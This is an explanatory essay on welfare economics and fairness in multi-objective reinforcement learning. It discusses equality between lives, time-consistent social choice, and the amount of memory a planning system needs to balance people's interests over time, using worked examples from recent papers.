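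The difference between additive and non-additive views may matter less when most lives are beyond the planner's influence. Tarsney and Thomas argue in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the real background population may be large enough for arguments that seem to assume additivity to work without it. On the average view, for example, if 100 billion people have an average lifetime welfare of a, adding one person with lifetime welfare u changes the average by about (u − a)/100 billion. The planner can therefore compare two small groups of possible people by adding up u − a within each group. The dead then affect only a, but that is enough to determine whether the couple should have their child.

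### Equality between whole lives

The case for choosing Ben depends partly on compensation. A visit to the dentist is unpleasant, but the patient herself benefits later. As *Separateness of Persons* explains, most people accept this kind of trade-off within one life, while some critics of utilitarianism think trading one person's harm for another's benefit neglects the boundaries between people. Those boundaries give the planner a reason to consider each life as a whole. A good second period can compensate Ben for his bad first one, but benefits to Ann cannot.

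This reason can be very strong. The planner that adds the square roots of lifetime totals would give 10 units to Ben rather than 29 to Ann, since √10 + √10 is about 6.3 and √39 is about 6.2. Someone who finds this excessive can choose a g that is closer to a straight line, so that past welfare still matters, but less.

However, equality doesn't seem to be only a matter of whole lives. Suppose Ben is Ann's servant for thirty years, and then they swap places for another thirty. Their lifetime totals are equal, but they are very unequal in every year. A planner that compares only totals would not count this arrangement as unequal, whereas one that compares people period by period would. An egalitarian could reasonably care about both, and would then need to decide how much Ben's past servitude should count against Ann's present need.

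### The shape of a life

People may also care about the past because the order of good and bad periods affects how good a life is. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argued that a life that begins badly and improves can be better than one that begins well and declines, even if both contain the same amount of welfare.

A liking for improvement is compatible with adding. Suppose that a life is worth its total plus half of every rise and minus half of every fall. Over two periods, this comes to

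x₀ + x₁ + ½(x₁ − x₀) = ½x₀ + 1½x₁.

The result is a weighted sum that gives the later period more weight. Over a longer life, the adjustments for the middle periods cancel, so only the first and last periods get new weights. A planner with these weights is still indifferent between Ann and Ben, because it gives everyone's second period the same weight regardless of what the first was like.

Now suppose that falls reduce the value of a life but rises add nothing. If Ben gets the units, Ann drops from 10 to 0, so her life is worth 5 and his 10. If Ann gets them, her life is worth 20 and his 0. A planner that adds the values of the two lives gives the units to Ann, for a total of 20 rather than 15. Here the past counts in favour of the person who was already better off, because her welfare would otherwise fall. A designer who decides that a planner should take account of the past therefore has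 to say why, since concern for equality and concern for the shape of a life can favour opposite choices.

Velleman's deeper point is that the value of a life depends partly on how its events are connected. He compares two lives. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, followed by a happy second marriage. In the other, the couple work through ten equally unhappy years and their marriage becomes happy. Each year may contain the same welfare in both lives, but the bad years helped produce the good ones in the second life and were simply a loss in the first. If that makes the second life better, no fixed set of weights on the years can represent the difference.

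If Velleman is right that the value of a life depends on its shape, periods are not separable, but lives still can be. Blackorby and colleagues could accept his view, because their axioms apply to lifetime utilities and don't require these to be sums of welfare at each time. Broome's comparison of one eighty-year life with two forty-year lives also concerns separability between times. A planner can take length and shape into account when it values each life, and then add up the values of the lives.

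### Memory, habit and hope

Defenders of adding welfare over periods have a good reply to some of these examples. If Ann suffers from losing what she was used to, her welfare in the second period is −5 rather than 0. Her life is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, and an ordinary sum gives the right answer. Fond memories and the hope of better times can similarly raise welfare. On this account, the past matters only through its effects on present welfare, though the planner may still need to know about the past to predict those effects.

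Taken too far, the reply makes additivity trivial. Let V be any way of valuing lives, however much it depends on their shape, and suppose it also gives a value to each unfinished life, with 0 for a life that has not begun. Define the "welfare" of period t as the change in V when that period is added:

w_t = V(x₀, …, x_t) − V(x₀, …, x_(t−1)).

If we add up w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, every term cancels except the last, and the sum is V. Every way of valuing a finite life is additive in this sense, so calling one additive doesn't distinguish it from the others.

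The reply is substantive only if we can establish how well someone is doing in a period without first deciding how good her whole life is. Ann's distress at losing what she had meets this test, because we could ask her about it or observe it. But suppose Ann and Ben both forget the first period entirely and it has no other lasting effect on them. An egalitarian who cares about whole lives will still choose Ben. His claim makes him feel no better or worse, so the only reason to count it as extra present welfare would be to make the sum match the egalitarian's choice. The reply therefore works for habit and memory but not for equality between lives, and it works for Velleman's marriages only if the couple's feelings explain the whole difference.

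### Equality under risk

Risk creates a difficulty for a planner that wants more equality between lives than people themselves would choose. *The Pareto Principle of Optimal Inequality* (Bommier and Zuber, 2012) derives this difficulty from the Pareto principle, time consistency and consequentialism. Consequentialism here means that the planner's preferences about the future do not depend on what might have happened in circumstances that never arose, though they may depend on what did happen.

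In the 2009 version of the article, Bommier and Zuber compare planners by which increases in inequality they accept. One option is more unequal than another if the worse-off person is worse off, the better-off person is better off, or both. One planner is at least as averse to inequality as another if the second accepts every increase in inequality that the first accepts. Bommier and Zuber prove that if both planners meet the conditions, they must rank all options the same way after the first period.

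To see why, suppose we change the case of Ann and Ben so that Ben has a 99% chance of getting 100 units in the second period. If he doesn't get them, the planner has 10 units to give to either Ann or Ben.

| Plan for the unlikely case | Ann's expected total | Ben's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Give the 10 units to Ann | 10.1 | 99.0 |
| Give the 10 units to Ben | 10.0 | 99.1 |

If the strict planner would choose Ben in the unlikely case, time consistency requires it to prefer the second plan at the outset, although that plan is more unequal. The mild planner must then accept the second plan too, and so choose Ben in the unlikely case. If the strict planner would choose Ann, the same argument applies with Ann as the probable winner of the 100 units, because consequentialism ensures that the choice in the unlikely case is the same whoever the probable winner was. The mild planner therefore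 always agrees with the strict one.

The planner's concern for equality must then come from the preferences of the people it serves. Blackorby and colleagues give a version of Harsanyi's theorem in which a planner that treats people alike must add up their expected utilities, without applying a g of its own. If Ann and Ben each care about their expected total, the planner is indifferent between giving the units to Ann and giving them to Ben. If each is instead correlation averse and maximises the expected value of S^0.68, where S is the total, giving the units to Ann is worth about 7.7 and giving them to Ben about 9.6, so the planner chooses Ben. But it can't give him extra priority on the ground that inequality is unfair.

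The result requires uncertainty, since planners that face none can differ in how much they dislike inequality. It also requires that either person could end up better off than the other. If Ben were certain to be worse off than Ann, a planner that gave him 60% of the weight would be more averse to inequality than one that gave him 50%, and both could meet the conditions.

Some people would rather give up consequentialism. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's planner has no reason to prefer tossing a coin for a prize over giving the prize directly to one person. A planner that values a fair chance might toss the coin, see Ann win, and refuse to toss it again because Ben has already had his chance. This planner is time consistent, but its choice depends on what might have happened.

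People do not seem to follow this pattern reliably. In an experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), subjects most often chose the option that was fair in prospect when deciding beforehand, then switched to the one that was fair in outcome when deciding afterwards. Andreoni and colleagues point out that these subjects could be described either as time-inconsistent consequentialists or as non-consequentialists.

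### Al and Bill

Ann and Ben did nothing to cause the inequality between them. Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, considers inequality that results from people's own choices. Al was born rich but spent everything and is now poor, while Bill was born poor but saved and is now comfortable. It isn't obvious that a planner should take from Bill to help Al, but it also seems harsh to leave Al in poverty.

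Miyagishima first considers a rule that ignores the past. If people have the same preferences and each will consume a constant amount from now on, the planner should approve a transfer to someone who would otherwise have nothing, as long as the giver stays better off than the recipient. No planner can satisfy this rule together with Pareto and time consistency, even when everybody has the same discount factor. The proof uses four plans for two people, Al and Bill. Both value consumption in proportion to its amount and have a discount factor of 0.5, so consuming a constant amount from period 1 onwards is worth the same as consuming that amount once in period 0.

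| Plan | Al in period 0 | Al in each later period | Bill in period 0 | Bill in each later period | Al's lifetime value | Bill's lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 22 | 8 |

In period 1, the rule favours plan 2 over plan 1, because plan 1 would leave Al with nothing. Time consistency requires the planner to have the same preference in period 0. But Al and Bill are each indifferent between plans 1 and 3, and between plans 2 and 4, so by Pareto indifference the planner must prefer plan 4 to plan 3. The rule requires the opposite, because plan 4 leaves Bill with nothing from period 1 onwards.

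Miyagishima gives up the rule and requires a planner to reduce inequality only when people's consumption is constant from the start, so that nobody's past choices can explain the inequality. Combined with Pareto, time consistency and continuity, this requirement leaves a single criterion. The planner converts each person's whole life, including the past, into the constant amount of consumption that would be equally good, and maximises the lowest of these amounts. In plan 1 these amounts are 10 for Al and 5 for Bill, so the planner takes nothing from Bill. If Bill had 30 in each later period instead of 10, his amount would be 15, and the planner would transfer 5 a period from him to Al, bringing both to 12.5.

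Miyagishima presents this as a compromise that can still rescue people who were imprudent. In plan 1, though, the planner leaves Al with nothing forever after one extravagant period, because a discount factor of 0.5 gives that period as much weight as all later periods combined. Someone wary of discounting will doubt that being rich when young makes an old man's hunger matter so little.

The criterion also measures what people consumed, not what they chose. The planner would do the same if thieves had taken Bill's money in period 0, or if Al's fortune had been a gift he had to spend at once. This is no problem in the case of Ann and Ben, where nobody is responsible for anything and the planner chooses Ben. But a designer who wants people to bear the consequences of their decisions would have to record those decisions as well as their results.

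Finally, the criterion gives absolute priority to whoever has the lowest lifetime amount. Miyagishima traces this to an extra axiom, which says that people's time preferences should not affect the ranking when everyone's consumption is constant. Without that axiom, a planner can give the worst off less than absolute priority and still be time consistent. The square-root planner, for example, does this by adding up a concave function of lifetime utilities.

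Once there is risk, both kinds of planner face Bommier and Zuber's result that a planner with its own view of equality will sometimes have to overrule people's choices, even when those people are consistent and well informed. Suppose two people can each have a lifetime total of 4 for certain or toss a coin for 10 or 0, and both prefer the toss because its expected value is 5. A planner that maximises the expected lowest total will approve if one coin decides for both, because the expected lowest total is then 5, which is more than the certain 4. If they toss separate coins, both win only a quarter of the time, so the expected lowest total is 2.5 and the planner refuses, although each person faces the same odds as before.

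## What a planning system must remember and compute

The planners in earlier sections need different information about the past. One that compares whole lives must track how well each person has done so far, while one whose weights shift at constant rates needs only the date. A designer can supply this information by adding it to the state, which is called state augmentation. But the planner then has to find a good action for every value the added information can take, so it helps to add as little as possible.

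A planner's memory doesn't need to distinguish between two histories that end in the same state if the planner should rank all continuations the same way after both. The dinner-eater, for example, has to remember whether she ate curry on Monday, but not who cooked it.

A complete record always contains enough information, but it is impractically large. According to Pitis, the number of possible records of length H can reach the order of (|S| + |A|)^H, with |S| states and |A| actions. With ten states and four actions, a record of 45 entries could take about 4 × 10⁵¹ forms.

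His remedy stores one number per objective, the running product of the discount factors applied to that person's weight. In the earlier example, Alice's factor was 0.8 in years when she was in debt and 0.9 in other years. Ten years allow 1,024 different sequences of debt but only eleven different products, because the order of the years doesn't affect the product. With constant factors, each date has only one possible product.

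### A hotel with two owners

In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) ask how hard it is to compute the best plan when people's discount factors differ. Their planner maximises the total of everyone's discounted sums, as judged on the first day. In their main example, Alice and Bob, whose yearly discount factors are 2/3 and 1/3, own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses $1 million that year instead, then earns $6 million in every later year. The values in the table come from the paper's formula and are in millions of dollars.

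| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The paper's appendix gives the highest total as 14.2, but the formula gives 14.11. The owners receive equal amounts each year, so they disagree only because Alice is more patient. She wants to expand at once, Bob never wants to, and the best joint plan is to wait two years before expanding.

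The first two rows show why. If they wait a year, Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67, which is 2.5 times as much. Each further year of waiting brings the same loss and gain when that year comes, but valued from the first day, Alice's loss is 2/3 of what it was for the year before and Bob's gain is 1/3. The ratio of his gain to her loss therefore halves every year, from 2.5 to 1.25 to 0.625, so waiting is worthwhile only in the first two years.

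The planner therefore needs only a counter, which can stop at two. It does not need to store what the hotel earned or what the owners did with the money. A planner that reset the owners to equal weight each year would always plan to wait two more years, so it would never expand, and the total would be 13.5.

A planner with no memory could instead decide whether to expand by tossing a weighted coin each year. Expanding with probability 1/4 gives a total of 13.67, which Bahmani and colleagues mistakenly report for carrying on without expanding with probability 1/4. The total in that case is about 13.25. The best probability of expanding is about 19%, which gives 13.68. This improves on never expanding by less than a third as much as the counter does.

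### Why forgetting makes planning harder

A designer who accepts that loss to get a simpler planner can still face a hard computation, because Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best memoryless strategy is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also give quick solutions to a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing for which no fast method is known.

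Their proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the solver must make each letter true or false so that every clause contains at least one correct statement. The proof turns the puzzle into a Markov decision process:

- Chance sends the planner to one of the letters or one of the clauses.
- At a letter, the planner picks one of two statements, "x is true" or "x is false". At a clause, it picks one of the clause's three statements. The route through a clause takes one step longer.
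- At the statement it picked, it chooses either an investment, which loses 1 immediately and gains 1 in every later period, or a loan, which does the reverse.

Two people with discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4 both receive these rewards. The investment is good for the first person and bad for the second. On the shorter route, their values for it add up to about −0.003, so the loan is better. One step later, discounting has shrunk the second person's loss more than the first person's gain, so the total is about +0.006 and the investment is better.

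A planner with a counter can borrow on the short route and invest on the long one, whichever statement it picked. A planner without a counter must always do the same thing at a given statement. To score as well, it must invest at at least one statement in every clause and borrow at at least one statement about every letter. We can then solve the puzzle by calling the statements where it invests correct.

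The problem is hard because one choice must serve for two dates, and it remains hard when the planner may randomise. The theorem concerns the worst cases, though, and some cases are easy. For example, finding the best coin for the hotel takes a few lines of calculus.

### How the counting algorithm works

With a counter, the problem becomes much easier. The algorithm in Bahmani and colleagues' paper first finds the long-run plan. It solves the problem for the most patient person alone and discards every action that is not best for her. If several actions remain, it chooses among them by the next most patient person's preferences, and so on. This is the long-run plan because any advantage to a more patient person eventually outweighs an advantage to a less patient one. The most patient person takes over only when the counter stops, whereas in Milgrom's theorem she is a dictator from the start.

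The algorithm then calculates, for every state and action, what each person would gain or lose from a single departure from the long-run plan. For a departure t periods later, it multiplies each gain or loss by that person's discount factor to the power t. It makes a separate copy of the states for each date and stops at the first date from which no departure can help.

To recognise that date, the algorithm adds up the gains and losses one person at a time, starting with the most patient. If none of these running totals is positive, none will be positive at any later date. In the hotel example, the long-run plan is to expand. In year 2, Alice loses 0.30 from waiting and Bob gains 0.19, so the running totals are −0.30 and −0.11 and the algorithm stops. It then finds the best plan by working backwards from that date, as in Bellman's method.

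For two people, the number of dates it has to consider is roughly

ln(gain / loss) / ln(γ₁ / γ₂)

where the gain is the less patient person's, the loss is the more patient person's, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the higher and lower discount factors. For the hotel this is ln 2.5 / ln 2, or 1.3, which rounds up to 2. With the same gain and loss but discount factors of 0.97 and 0.95, the planner would have to count to 44.

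If the factors are extremely close, the count can become enormous. Bahmani and colleagues therefore assume that factors are "reasonably spaced", which means that 1/(γ₁/γ₂ − 1) is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem's description. The algorithm then runs in polynomial time. They also give a family of examples that violates this assumption, with factors of n/(2n − 1) and (n + 1)/(2n + 1). The count is 762 when n is 10, about 120,000 when n is 100, and about 16.6 million by their formula when n is 1,000, so each extra digit in n multiplies it by more than a hundred. (The paper prints the last count as 165,953,878, apparently because a decimal point is missing.)

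When n is 1,000, the two factors differ by only 0.00000025, and treating them as equal changes the value of any plan by at most about a millionth of the largest reward for one period. A designer who can tolerate that error can merge the two factors and doesn't need to count.

The running times are encouraging, but they come from randomly generated problems with two actions per state. For two people, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. In problems with 30 states, it fell from about 0.3 seconds to about 0.01 seconds as the ratio between the two factors rose from 1.32 to 16. The algorithm also handled a problem with 101 people and 30 states.

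The largest problems had six people and 100,000 states. The main plot for these problems leaves out the step of solving each person's problem separately, which took most of the computing time, so it shows that the counter adds little computing time but not that the whole calculation is fast. The algorithm also needs constant discount factors and a full list of states, actions and probabilities, which nobody has for a real household.

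### Remembering who has had what

Bahmani and colleagues' planner can ignore past rewards because they cancel out of a sum. They don't cancel out if its objective favors more equal totals, as in the case of Ann and Ben. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example with Gini-style weights. The planner weights the lower of two people's totals by 0.8 and the higher by 0.2. So far, the first person has received 10 and the second nothing.

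| Action | Rewards from now on | Welfare of these rewards alone | Totals including the past | Welfare of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| 2 | (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

A planner that looks only ahead chooses action 2 because that action treats the two people equally from now on. Action 1 is better when the past is included. If the second person had received the 10 instead, action 1 would lead to totals of (0, 20), so the right choice depends on a record that the current state may not contain.

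Standard learning algorithms also expect a reward at every step, but this planner's goal is a non-linear function of final totals. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, solve both problems at once. They add the accrued totals R to the state and define the reward for a step as the change in welfare:

φ(R + r) − φ(R)

Here r lists what each person receives in this step, and φ is the welfare function. In the example, welfare is 2 before the choice, so the reward is 8 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Over a whole run, the changes in welfare add up to the final welfare minus the initial welfare. The same cancellation made additivity trivial in the previous section, but here it lets an ordinary algorithm optimize a goal that is not additive in people's rewards.

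Keeping a running total for each person makes the state larger. If each person receives either 0 or 1 a year, there are 46 possible totals per person after 45 years. This makes 2,116 combinations for two people and about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten, while a clock has the same few dozen values however many people there are. Storing one number per person takes almost no memory, but the planner may have to plan for a huge number of combinations. A planner that uses a neural network can avoid listing them, because the network takes the totals as inputs and estimates values for combinations it wasn't trained on.

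A designer must also decide whether to equalise people's prospects or their outcomes. Suppose a planner gives one prize to one of two people in each of two rounds. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it needs no memory and each person's expected total is one prize, but half the time the same person wins twice. With a weight of 0.8 on the smaller total and 0.2 on the larger, the welfare of the expected totals is 1, while the expected welfare of the actual totals is 0.7. A planner that remembers the first winner can give the second prize to the other person and score 1 on both measures. Siddique and colleagues say they want to maximise the welfare of expected totals, but their theorem about the augmented state concerns expected welfare.

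### What the simulations found

In their paper on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues compare a learning method with and without accrued rewards in the state. They use three simulations, with five runs of each: managing sea otters and the abalones they eat, gathering resources on a grid, and advertising seven products. In the sea otter simulation, they report higher welfare for the version that kept accrued rewards.

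They also measured hypervolume, which reflects the range and quality of the trade-offs a method offers. Adding accrued rewards raised it by about 21% in the gathering task (from 16.9 to 20.4), about 5% in the wildlife simulation, and less than 1% in advertising. But the state in the gathering task already included a count of each resource collected, so accrued rewards gave the agent little new information there. Something other than memory may explain part of that improvement.

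The paper on inference-time alignment proposes a way to make an agent fairer without retraining it. The original agent maximises total reward. A second network takes the state and the accrued totals as input and scores each action by its expected effect on welfare. The system then multiplies the original agent's probability for each action by e^(λ × score) and rescales, where λ sets the weight on fairness. If the original agent's probabilities for two actions are 0.9 and 0.1, and their scores are −1 and +1, the new probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45 at λ = 1, and about 0.14 and 0.86 at λ = 2.

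In one simulation, the agent harvests four crops that regrow at different speeds, and fairness means collecting a reasonable amount of each. The table shows average rewards over five runs with the PPO learning algorithm.

| Agent | Total reward | Reward from the least-collected crop | Reward from the most-collected crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for total reward | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Same agent, adjusted afterwards | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
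| Trained for fairness | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment reduced the paper's measure of inequality, the coefficient of variation, from 1.00 to 0.88 and also raised the total. But it barely helped the most neglected crop. With two other learning algorithms, that crop's reward never rose above 0.22, even for agents trained for fairness. The adjustment was more effective in the wildlife simulation, where Siddique and colleagues found that it protected the smaller population better than training for fairness did.

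One likely reason for the poor result with crops is that the second network learns what happens if something close to the original agent takes over after the next step. Walking several steps to a neglected crop then looks pointless, because the original agent would probably turn back. If so, the planner must remember who has had too little and also be able to carry out a long plan to help them.

### Letting the past fade

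Adding past utilities to the state for the sake of fairness goes back to work by Parand Alamdari and colleagues. According to Kumar and Yeoh's *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), Alamdari's group treated fairness over time as a goal that depends on history, and showed that remembering past utilities makes the problem Markovian again. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), Toryn Klassen and colleagues suggested applying this approach to AI systems that serve people with conflicting values. Such a system could reflect different people's values at different times, as long as it kept track of how satisfied each person had been.

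Kumar and Yeoh object that a full total can grow without limit. They propose a total that fades:

Z(next) = γ_p × Z + u

where u is what the person receives in this step and γ_p is a discount factor for the past. If u is at most 1 and γ_p is 0.9, Z can never exceed 10. Suppose the planner rounds totals to the nearest 0.1. It then needs about 100 values per person at any horizon, whereas full totals need about 10,000 after 1,000 steps. For two people, that is 10,000 combinations against 100 million. Kumar and Yeoh report that a learning agent found fair policies with fading totals but failed with full totals as the horizon grew.

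The problem is smaller for some welfare functions. Under Gini-style weights, adding the same amount to everyone's total never changes the planner's choice, so the planner needs to know only the gaps between people's totals. These gaps stay small if it is succeeding.

Fading also changes who gets what. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. Suppose each step brings one unit, and the planner gives it to whoever has the lower remembered total. With full totals, Bob receives the next ten units. With γ_p = 0.9, he receives five in a row before Alice gets another, and he never makes up the rest of the gap. This seems reasonable if Bob was absent, since nobody treated him unfairly, but much worse if he was there all along and the planner neglected him. The formula gives the same allocation in both cases, so a designer should not choose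 γ_p just to make learning easier.

A better practical argument for fading is that it limits the effect of errors in estimating welfare. Siddique and colleagues assume that the system can observe each person's reward, but in a household it would have to estimate welfare. If it overestimates Ann's welfare by 1 every year, a full total will be 30 too high after thirty years, and the planner won't be able to detect the large shortfall it should make up. With γ_p = 0.9, the error in a fading total never exceeds 10.

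The same kind of formula can describe habits. Economists often assume that people compare their spending with a habit stock, a fading average of what they spent before. Suppose Ann's stock each year is half of last year's stock plus half of last year's spending. If she has spent 10 a year for a long time and then drops to 4, she is 6 below her habit in the first year, 3 below in the second and 1.5 below in the third. The planner again has to remember only one number, her current stock. But the rate at which her habit fades is a claim about Ann that evidence could correct, whereas γ_p expresses a judgment about how long a past advantage should count against someone.

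### What each kind of planner has to store

| What the planner does | What it must store | How much this grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adds everyone's welfare with one shared, constant discount factor | Nothing | Not at all |
| Applies the same weights afresh at every date | Nothing | Not at all |
| Keeps its first-day ranking when people have different constant discount factors | A clock | By one each period, until the long-run plan takes over |
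| Keeps its first-day ranking when discount factors depend on events, or when people have non-additive recursive preferences | A weight or a promised value for each person | One number per person, however long the history |
| Makes people's lifetime totals more equal | Accrued welfare for each person | One number per person, with a range that grows unless the past fades |
| Serves people whose welfare depends on what they are used to | A habit stock for each person | One number per person, within a fixed range |

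A planner may need more than one of these. For instance, Siddique and colleagues note that a planner that equalises discounted totals must store the current discount as well as the totals, which amounts to adding a clock.

The evidence for these methods comes from worked examples, randomly generated problems and simulations. None of it shows a deployed general-purpose AI system using such a store to balance people's interests over time. A language model keeps earlier text in its context, as Siddique and colleagues point out, while a standard reinforcement learning policy sees only the current state. But a transcript showing that Alice got her way in the last five disagreements does not determine how much this should count in Bob's favour in the sixth.
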